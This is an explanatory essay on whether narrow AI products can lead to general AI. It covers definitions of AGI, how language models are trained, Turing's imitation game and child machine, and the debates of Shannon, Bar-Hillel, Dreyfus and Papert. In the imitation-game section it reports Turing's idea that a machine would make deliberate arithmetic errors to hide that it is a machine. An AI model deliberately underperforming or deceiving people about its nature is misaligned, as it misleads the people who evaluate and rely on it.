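# Can narrow AI products lead to artificial general intelligence? The routes, the evidence and Turing's thinking machine

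## Narrow AI, general AI and the question between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or driving a car. For most of its commercial history, it has produced systems that each do one job, which researchers now call narrow AI. Researchers also have a larger ambition, now called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alan Turing made it testable in 1950 when he proposed that a machine might answer typed questions on almost any subject well enough to pass for a person. People in the field have argued for decades over whether narrow AI leads to AGI, partly because they mean different things by "general" and by "leads to".

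### What makes a system narrow

In 2005, the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil gave a much-quoted definition of narrow AI as AI that "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", and performs it at least as well as people do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this definition alongside a 2014 passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that calculators already beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess. Bostrom contrasted such machines with ones that would have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

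Kurzweil's definition includes a standard of skill, which is a minor problem because a bad chess program is just as narrow as a good one. A clearer definition is that a narrow system performs a fixed, limited set of tasks, whether well or badly. Three products show how varied such systems can be.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of narrow AI. Its engineers gave it the rules of chess, a very fast search through possible moves and a formula for scoring positions, none of which equipped it to do anything but play chess.

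A recommender, the software that picks the next video or pair of shoes to show someone, is narrow for a different reason. Deep Blue for the most part did not learn. A recommender does, but it learns to predict only one thing. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Developers collect past cases, each pairing inputs with a known outcome, and adjust the system until it reproduces those outcomes, hoping it will also be right about new cases. For a recommender, the inputs might be a viewer's history and the details of a film, and the outcome whether the viewer watched it. A developer who wants a different prediction will usually build a different system from scratch.

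Driving software is the hardest of the three to call narrow. It has to recognise a cyclist, predict where she is going and plan a path around her, on streets that nobody designed for it. This takes several skills, but they all serve the single task of driving. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move if someone held the board up to its cameras, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

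"Narrow" describes the range of jobs a system can do, which varies independently of its skill. A narrow job can be difficult, valuable or both. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate but general.

### Two axes on which definitions of AGI differ

AGI has no agreed definition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the proposed definitions along two axes in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want to drop the term, partly because they deny that human intelligence is general, but their classification is useful even to readers who reject the rest of their argument.

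Definitions of AGI differ partly in whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI in terms of performance, as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and amount of practice. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent by this measure.

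The other axis is which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish four scopes:

- *Anything at all.* Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and by a wide range they meant every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
- *Anything important*, whether or not people can do it. Goldfeder and colleagues put their own proposal here: a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in where people are incapable.
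- *Anything humans can do.* Hassabis's description belongs here, with its restriction to cognitive tasks. So does *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- *Anything humans can do that is important*, which in practice tends to mean work that somebody pays for.

The best-known definition of that economic kind is in the Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) separates two requirements in it, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. The definition is stricter than Hassabis's in that the system must outperform people, not just match them.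 It is looser in that it covers only most economically valuable work and leaves out abilities nobody pays for, such as following a family quarrel.

These differences affect who or what counts as generally intelligent. A bright ten-year-old does well by Chollet's measure but doesn't meet OpenAI's definition at all. A system that could do most of today's paid work when released, but could never learn a trade invented a year later, would meet OpenAI's definition and do badly by Chollet's measure.

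There are objections both to defining AGI by what a system can do and to defining it by what it can learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues against the performance definition on the grounds that a result on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is usually chosen by the party claiming to have built AGI. The paper also grants that if a machine produces expert work across a wide range of paid occupations, someone who still demands a further ingredient called generality can seem to be raising a metaphysical objection to a practical fact. Goldfeder and colleagues favour the learning definition because it has a natural measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task, whereas a performance definition requires endless tests. But someone also has to choose the tasks used to measure learning.

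Whether AGI is defined by what a system can already do or by what it can learn matters more to the relation between narrow and general AI than the question of scope. If AGI means being able to do a long list of tasks, a developer could in principle reach it by adding narrow skills, but that would not be enough by itself if AGI means being able to learn tasks that are not yet on any list. A common-sense definition covers both views: AGI is a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can. Because the two views differ so much, anyone who claims that AGI is near, or here, should say which one they mean.

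### The ground in between

Many current systems fit neither label. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts for governments, uses a third term, "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term does not imply that they match a person at every task. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the EU's guidelines, notes that a model limited to transcribing speech or sharpening images does not count as general-purpose AI, even if it meets the guidelines' indicative criterion for inclusion.

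Without a term for AI between narrow and general, writers end up using "narrow" inconsistently. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function at human level or better, and reports that most experts place present AI in that category. The same passage describes ChatGPT as strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but weak in long-term memory, and reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57% on a test framework spanning ten cognitive domains. These systems perform more than a single function, so the passage makes sense only if "narrow" means "not yet AGI".

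Some researchers treat generality as a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues offered a binary choice between narrow and general in 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 and proposed a scale of five levels, of which only the highest covers the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. On such a scale, a system can become more general without being fully general.

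### How developers train a model

The breadth of the systems in this middle ground comes mostly from how developers train them. Each system is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, which hold what the network has learned.

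A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The developer feeds the network a passage with the continuation hidden, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It then receives a penalty based on the probability it gave the correct piece. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. An algorithm works out how to adjust each weight to make the penalty slightly smaller, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer is the piece that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

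Developers next use *fine-tuning*, which means training the same network further on a smaller, more specific set of data. The report's example is training a general-purpose model further on a large collection of radiological images. Developers also use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the weights shift to make similar high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs correctly.

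All of these stages act on one set of weights, in sharp contrast to the recommender. Wang and colleagues stress that fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, and that the person doing it need not know how the original was built.

Taken literally, next-word prediction is a narrow task, about as specific as chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that it is special because a system cannot predict text well without learning grammar and a good deal about the world. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about whether models represent meaning, but they agree that pretraining produces an internal representation that is useful for many tasks nobody trained the model to do. A model trained on a narrow task is therefore not necessarily narrow itself.

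### The product and the model inside it

A product is what a company offers users for stated tasks, and the model is a component of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A product and its model can differ widely in breadth, for example in a coding assistant.

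Claude Code is a product that the AI company Anthropic built to help programmers. It combines Claude, a general-purpose language model, with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model gathers information, acts, checks what happened and repeats. This makes it an *agent*, a model that uses tools over many steps. *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) reports that Anthropic's staff had also been using Claude Code for research, video creation and note-taking. According to the company, a program that can open files and run commands on a computer can do most kinds of digital work, not just coding. Anthropic therefore changed the name of the underlying toolkit from "Claude Code" to "Claude Agent".

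Customers had done the same. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) recounts that developers first used the coding tool for coding and then "for almost everything else", and it introduces a second product, built on the same foundations, for people who do not program. In Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork*, software development accounts for 8.7% of use, against 16.4% for writing and other content. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the low share for programming is not very surprising, since Anthropic aimed Cowork at office work.

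People used Claude Code for a growing list of jobs, but it was not a narrow AI that grew into a general one. The model could already draft a memo before anyone built a coding tool around it, and the tools would have worked on a folder of receipts from the first day. Heavy training on code may also have made the model better at other things, but the product's sales history is not evidence of that. Assessing any claim that a specialised product became general requires checking how broad its model was at the start.

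### Three questions in one

"Can narrow AI lead to AGI?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

*Does success at a narrow task show that general intelligence is near?* That depends on whether a machine could do the task without general ability, as Deep Blue did with chess. If it could, an observer learns something about the task but rather little about how far away AGI is.

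Success in narrow AI might cause progress toward AGI even if it isn't itself a sign of that progress. Profits from a recommender system can pay for unrelated research, and a method invented for a board game may work on other problems. Narrow success could also slow progress toward AGI if profitable specialities draw money and talent away from the general problem.

*Can narrow systems themselves become a general one, or combine to make one?* Kurzweil thought so. In the 2005 book that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he expected that better algorithms and the combination of many methods into intricate architectures would mean that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow". His forecast includes both a single system taking on more and more tasks and separate systems working together to do what none of them can do alone. A company could already put a chess program, a recommender and a driving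 system behind one menu and have a product that does three jobs. The difficulty would be getting that product to do a fourth job that none of its parts was built for.

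## What Turing proposed in 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a test in which an examiner may ask a machine about anything, and then asked how engineers might build a machine to pass it. A product that combined a chess program, a recommender and a driving system would do badly on this test. Turing was a British mathematician at Manchester University, which had one of the first working electronic computers. He did not use the term "artificial intelligence", which came into use only after his death, as Jack Copeland notes in *The Essential Turing*. But his ambition was general, and on the paper's last page he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

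### The imitation game

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. To answer the original question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which he thought absurd.

The game is first played by three people and no machine. An interrogator, in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, questions them both, and at the end has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help. She gains little by insisting that she is the woman, since the man can type the same thing. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter line, so that their voices don't reveal who is who.

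A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaces "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine plays as when a man does. For example, if interrogators were wrong in four out of ten games with a man in the role, a machine would have to mislead them in about four out of ten.

Turing described more than one version of the game. A few pages later the machine's opponent is a man, and in the forecast he refers only to "the right identification". Most later readers have taken the interrogator's task to be telling a machine from a person of either sex.

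The game tests breadth because the interrogator chooses the questions. Turing thought that question and answer would suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and claims never to have been able to write poetry. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. Given a chess position with three pieces on the board, the witness finds checkmate in one move after 15 seconds. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't point out the error, but he explains later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

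A calculator could do the sum and a chess program could find the mate, but neither could do both. The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions, and Turing compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a witness who has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. These answers require knowledge of metre, flattery, Dickens and how people use general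 phrases, and a machine that had only stored the sonnet would fail at the first question.

Turing also meant the typed channel to draw a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalise a machine for being unable to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for being slower than an aeroplane. The witnesses may boast of their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration, so a machine could win without being able to cross a room.

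Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet lose the game because it does it so differently from a person. A man pretending to be a machine would also fail, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not worry anyone who has a machine that does play well. On this view, a win counts in a machine's favour even though a loss is only weak evidence that it cannot think.

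### The forecast

Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time. He expected these computers to have about 10^9 binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes.

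The 70 per cent figure is Turing's prediction of how well machines would play the game by about 2000, though later writers often treat it as the pass mark of a "Turing test". The game's own standard remains the comparison with a human player. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing guessed the size of the store from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that the brain used most of its capacity for keeping visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if playing the imitation game well needed more than 10^9 digits, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9, so he expected a machine that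 could converse on almost anything to need no more than half the storage of an encyclopaedia. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 digits, making it some six thousand times too small. He did not think that computers would need to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

Turing admitted that he had little evidence for any of this. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, later said that Turing meant the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines.

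Part of that persuasion dealt with what people now call narrow machines. Turing observed that a person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each "designed for a very limited purpose" and useless for a slightly different one, and naturally concludes that machines have to be like that. He blamed many of these limits on lack of storage, and even claimed that criticizing a machine for its lack of variety was just a way of saying that it had too little storage. That seems too strong, since a laptop today has far more than 10^9 binary digits of memory, and a chess program running on it still only plays chess. Turing's view that the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming" is more convincing.

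### Why a universal machine is not a general one

Turing had particular confidence in digital computers because any one of them can do the work of all the others. His argument concerns what he called *discrete-state machines*, which jump from one definite state to another with no intermediate states that matter.

Turing gave the toy example of a wheel with three positions that clicks round to the next one every second, unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in the third position. A small table describes the machine completely. With the lever off, position 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads back to 1. With the lever on, each position leads to itself. A digital computer that stores this table can use the present position and the state of the lever to look up the next position, then report whether the lamp is lit. An observer who received only typed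 reports could not tell the computer from the wheel.

The same procedure works for any discrete-state machine, however many states it has, provided that the computer has enough storage and works fast enough. Turing therefore called digital computers *universal machines*. Speed aside, one computer could calculate both payrolls and gunnery tables with different programs, so nobody would have to design a separate machine for each job.

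A universal computer is not necessarily a general intelligence, because, as Turing writes in the paper, it "must be programmed afresh for each new machine which it is desired to mimic". A computer that has been imitating the wheel can't play chess until someone writes and loads a chess program. Turing had explained why in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which Copeland reprints. To make the universal machine imitate another machine, an operator gives it a description of that machine. All the complexity of the imitated machine is in that description rather than in the universal machine. Deep Blue's ability to play chess likewise came from what its engineers put into it.

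Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, makes the gap clearer. A man with paper, a pencil and a rubber who strictly follows written rules is in effect a universal machine. Turing then imagined a person whose upbringing had made him a universal machine and nothing else. This person would carry out complicated orders, even ridiculous ones, without any common sense, and then sink into a comatose state. Turing added that "creatures not unlike this can really be found," but that most people behave quite differently.

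Because digital computers are universal, if some discrete-state machine could play the imitation game well, an ordinary digital computer with enough storage and speed could too, given the right program. There is therefore no need to look for exotic hardware. But universality doesn't establish that such a program exists or show how to write it.

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing thought the game would need a program of about 10^9 digits, and he estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty people would write 1.1 × 10^9 digits in fifty years if they worked every day, or 0.9 × 10^9 if they worked 300 days a year. He concluded that about sixty workers might do the job in that time, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and that a quicker method seemed desirable.

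Muggleton, a computer scientist who has lectured on this part of the paper, reads it as showing that programming by hand would take a prohibitive amount of labor, though Turing's wording is milder. Three thousand person-years is a big project, but governments and companies have since paid for far bigger ones. The greater difficulty is probably Turing's assumption that no work would be thrown away, since programmers spend much of their time finding and correcting their own mistakes.

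Programming by hand has a further problem, which the sum does not cover. Turing described programming as asking a person how he does a job and then translating the answer into instructions. That works for long division, but much less well for knowing that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, because people can do this without being able to state the rule they follow. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing agreed that nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. For example, a person may have one rule for a red traffic light and another for a green one, and then meet lights that show both. Turing was answering a different objection and did not apply this point to hand programming, but it is a stronger argument against hand programming than the amount of labour required.

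### The child machine

Turing's quicker method was to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. A programmer would have to supply only the initial state. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. As a first approximation, he assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

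Turing remarked in a footnote that the child machine would be a program in a digital computer. The plan avoids the limit on universality because the programmers write one program and then teach it each new subject through lessons instead of writing new code.

Turing had already worked on what such a notebook might look like. His 1948 report describes networks of simple units wired together at random. Each unit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1; otherwise it outputs 1. In one type of network, every connection has a small switching circuit. One setting swaps 0 and 1, and another always outputs 1, which in effect cuts the connection. By setting the switches suitably, a trainer can make the random network do a particular job.

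Turing claimed that a large enough network of this type could do any job required of it. Copeland points out that this is false if each switch can only swap or cut. No such network can compute, for instance, whether exactly one of two inputs is a 1. The claim holds if the switches can also pass a signal on unchanged. Turing worked with pencil and paper and seems never to have simulated such a network on a computer.

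He wanted the networks to model the infant cortex, the outer part of the brain. He noted that people on the two sides of the Channel speak different languages because the same parts of their brains have received different training, not because there are separate French-speaking and English-speaking parts. He inferred that large areas of the cortex have no fixed function at birth, and that teaching organises them. If he was right, one mechanism can acquire many skills. A general machine needs this ability, which a collection of separately built skills lacks.

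Turing warned that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter teaches one, sees how well it learns, changes the design and tries again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

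Turing thought the machine could not be taught exactly as a child is. It would have no legs, so it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, and if it were sent to school, he wrote, the other children would make excessive fun of it. He did not think missing limbs or eyes mattered much. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from infancy and still received an education, and he took her case to show that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

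Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through reward and punishment. The engineer builds it so that actions shortly before a punishment signal become unlikely to be repeated, and actions before a reward signal become more likely. These definitions don't assume that the machine has feelings. Developers now call this general approach reinforcement learning. Turing had taught one child machine a few things this way, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

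Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way of communicating, the pupil receives at most about one binary digit of information per signal, because each signal is either a reward or a punishment. His example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the words and receiving a blow for every wrong guess, which would take a great many blows. If a teacher had to supply all 10^9 binary digits of Turing's proposed store in this way, at one signal a second, day and night, the lessons would last almost 32 years.

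The teacher therefore also needs what Turing called "unemotional" channels. The teacher can use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and can then convey a great deal in a single sentence. This is a strong reason to teach language early to any such machine, since the machine can use it to learn other skills.

Turing thought opinions might vary on how much to build into the child machine at the start, and he did not choose between the two designs he described. One was to keep the machine as simple as possible. The other was to program in a complete system of logical inference, with a store of facts, conjectures, theorems and statements made on authority, so that the machine would begin with much more than a blank notebook. In his example of the second design, the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, and the machine records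 as a fact that the teacher said so. It already holds the statement that everything the teacher says is true. From the two it derives the order to do its homework, and it starts the homework because the programmer has made it act on any order it derives in this way.

Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation seem fixed. He replied that the basic rules do stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He also warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He used this against the old objection that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do, since after enough education it would do particular things that nobody had ordered.

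The imitation game doesn't strictly require a machine to learn. An interrogator sees only the answers, so a program that sixty people had written by hand could in principle win. The game measures what a system can already do, whereas the child machine is a proposal about how it might learn, and definitions of AGI still differ over which of these they emphasize. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) granted that engineers could build a machine elaborate enough to do well in any given range of tests, but he did not count that as adequate proof of intelligence. He thought a machine that learned from experience would be "much more impressive".

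### Chess, ciphers or English

Turing changed his mind over the years about which subject the machine should take up first. In the 1947 lecture he favoured a small one, hoping for real progress with a store of a few million digits, especially if experimenters kept to "some rather limited field such as the game of chess". He thought it would probably be quite easy to write instructions that would beat an average player, but he would not consider such a victory "very significant". He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and chess suited this because the opponent's moves would keep the machine in contact with human beings and let it adapt to their standards.

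Turing's 1948 report discusses the options in more detail. He first considered replacing every part of a man with machinery, including cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, and wheels. The machine would have to roam the countryside to learn things for itself, putting ordinary people at serious risk, and it would still have no experience of food, sex or sport. He called this the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but thought it far too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead to build a brain with little or no body, and listed five fields where it might be used: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

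Turing judged these fields largely by how little contact with the outside world they needed. Games and cryptography needed the least, and translation and mathematics needed more. Learning languages would be the most impressive achievement because it was the most human of these activities, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. He expected cryptography, which he had worked on during the war, to be the most rewarding because it closely resembled physics. An intercepted message corresponds to the physicist's evidence, the cipher system to the laws of the universe, and the key for the day to a physical constant to be determined. A machine that broke ciphers would be doing something like science, on material that a computer could easily handle. Turing's superior at the National Physical Laboratory dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay", and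 Turing never published it.

By 1950 Turing was again considering language as a starting point. At the end of the paper, he wrote that many people thought it best to begin with a very abstract activity such as chess. Others could argue for spending whatever it took on the machine's sense organs and then teaching it English by pointing things out and naming them, as one does for a child. He did not explain why he now took the English plan seriously. The Helen Keller example may be part of the reason, though it fits poorly with the call for expensive sense organs. He did not know which plan was right and thought that people should try both.

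The two plans differ in how much success at them would reveal. English gives access to nearly every other subject, and the interrogator in the game uses it to ask about all of them. Chess gives access to chess, and by Turing's own estimate a program could beat an average player without learning anything. The machine he hoped to reach by either plan differs from a typical narrow product, such as a recommender, on four points:

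| | Turing's machine | A recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Range of questions | Almost any subject that typed questions can cover | One prediction, such as whether a viewer will watch a film |
| Source of competence | A fairly simple program, then an education | Past cases of that one prediction |
| Learning after construction | Supplies most of its abilities, and a teacher can add subjects | At most, updates from new cases of the same prediction |
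| Test of success | Interrogators go wrong as often as they do with a human player | The share of its predictions that prove right |

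## Whether success at one task is a first step

Turing doubted that a machine's victory at chess would mean much. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, expected more from chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance, but hoped it would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems" of a similar nature and greater significance. People have argued ever since about whether success at a narrow task gives any reason to expect success at a broader one.

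### Shannon's wedge

Shannon listed eight kinds of machine that might follow. They would design electrical filters, design switching circuits, route telephone calls, do symbolic mathematics, translate between languages, make decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrate a melody, and carry out logical deductions. He thought all of them were possible in the immediate future.

He grouped these jobs with chess because they differed from ordinary computing in the same ways. The machine would work on chess positions, circuits or words instead of numbers. It would need general principles, something like judgement, and much trial and error. Its answers would vary in quality rather than being either right or wrong. Chess was a convenient place to start because its rules define the moves and the goal exactly, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. People also generally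 believed that good chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

A perfect chess player would follow every line of play to the end of the game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one of these lines every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

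His program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts Black's total from White's. The king is worth 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Smaller terms penalise weak pawns and reward having many available moves. The program chooses the move that leaves it with the best score after the opponent's most damaging reply. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies would leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the move that leads to +1.

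For work on chess to help with other problems, some part of a chess program has to work outside chess. Looking ahead and assuming the opponent's best reply carries over easily to draughts, but the values of the pieces don't. Neither helps much with translation, because nobody can list the legal moves in translating a sentence or say how many points a good move is worth. Computers now do most of the jobs on Shannon's list, including translation. Engineers mostly achieved this with methods developed for those jobs or by training systems on examples, and very little of it came from extending chess programs.

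Others drew much larger conclusions from early programs. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected their range to grow until it matched that of the human mind, and he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The programs of the late 1950s could play chess only at a basic level, according to the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves*. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years after Simon's prediction, but it could only play chess.

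### The first-step fallacy

The Israeli philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named this kind of reasoning. He had worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he organised the subject's first international conference in 1952, and the experience made him sceptical. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) criticised colleagues who still hoped for a machine that translated well without human help.

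Bar-Hillel's best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a short passage about a child looking for his toy box. People understand it easily because they know that a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen, so "pen" has to mean a playpen (Asia Times, 2020). He argued that a machine could store the whole passage, analyse its grammar across sentences and still fail, because the passage doesn't include the sizes of the objects.

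Bar-Hillel used the phrase "the fallacy of the first step" for the assumption that a machine which does something badly will soon do it well. He thought that going from not doing a task at all to doing it badly was usually a much shorter step than going from doing it badly to doing it well. His warning applied to progress within a single task.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied it to AI as a whole. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the fallacy as the belief that researchers are already moving slowly along a single path that leads to AI, and that even a trivial gain in a program brings them closer to it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In 2012, Hubert Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the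 sky by carrying on.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum first among four common fallacies about AI. She points out that people described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records her explanation of why the mistake is natural. If a program extracts information from texts, people say it is "reading" them, and may then assume that it does what a human reader does.

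In premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. People usually choose or arrange narrow tasks so that a machine can do them without common sense, the everyday knowledge that tells a reader which kind of pen is meant.
2. General intelligence requires common sense.
3. If a task doesn't require an ability, success at the task is no evidence that the method behind it can supply the ability.
4. Success at such narrow tasks is therefore no evidence that the same method will produce general intelligence.

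This is a good argument against Simon's reasoning, but how far it applies depends on the task, because some narrow tasks require common sense. Bar-Hillel chose translation as his example for that reason, so a machine that translated well across all kinds of text would be better evidence than one that won at chess.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a method has a 10% chance of leading to general intelligence. The method has a 90% chance of winning at chess if it does lead there and an 80% chance if it is a dead end. A win should raise the observer's estimate only to about 11%, because dead-end methods usually win too. But if dead-end methods had only a 10% chance of succeeding at some other task, and the chance for methods that lead to general intelligence were still 90%, success at that task should raise the estimate from 10% to 50%.

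The first-step argument shows that early success doesn't guarantee reaching general intelligence. It doesn't rule out a path to it, because a lack of evidence that a method will work is not evidence that it will fail. Dreyfus sometimes went further and wrote that there was no reason to think AI was possible. To support that claim, he needed separate arguments about what computers can't do, which had drawn an angry reply decades earlier.

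### Papert and the Wright brothers

Dreyfus had been making related arguments since the 1960s. He divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could manage only two. His evidence was a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Draughts programs played well, for example, but a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program. Dreyfus concluded that intelligence was not a continuum and that researchers were close to the limit of what digital computers could do.

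In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, accused Dreyfus, who also taught there, of mistaking unfinished work for impossible work. Papert suspected that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were still full of programming errors. While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a newer program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

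Papert thought this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place, and nobody should trust his way of finding it. If good tournament chess was not significant, the boundary lay beyond what most people can do, so calling it near made little sense.

Papert also defended narrow work as a guide to what to try next. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, but he thought nobody should judge it by its length. Earlier designers had tried to build aircraft that were stable by themselves. The Wrights made theirs unstable enough for a pilot to control, and later builders could use that idea. Greenblatt had similarly designed his chess program to be easy for programmers to understand and change. A narrow system can therefore help the field through what its builders learn, even if nobody ever broadens the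 system itself.

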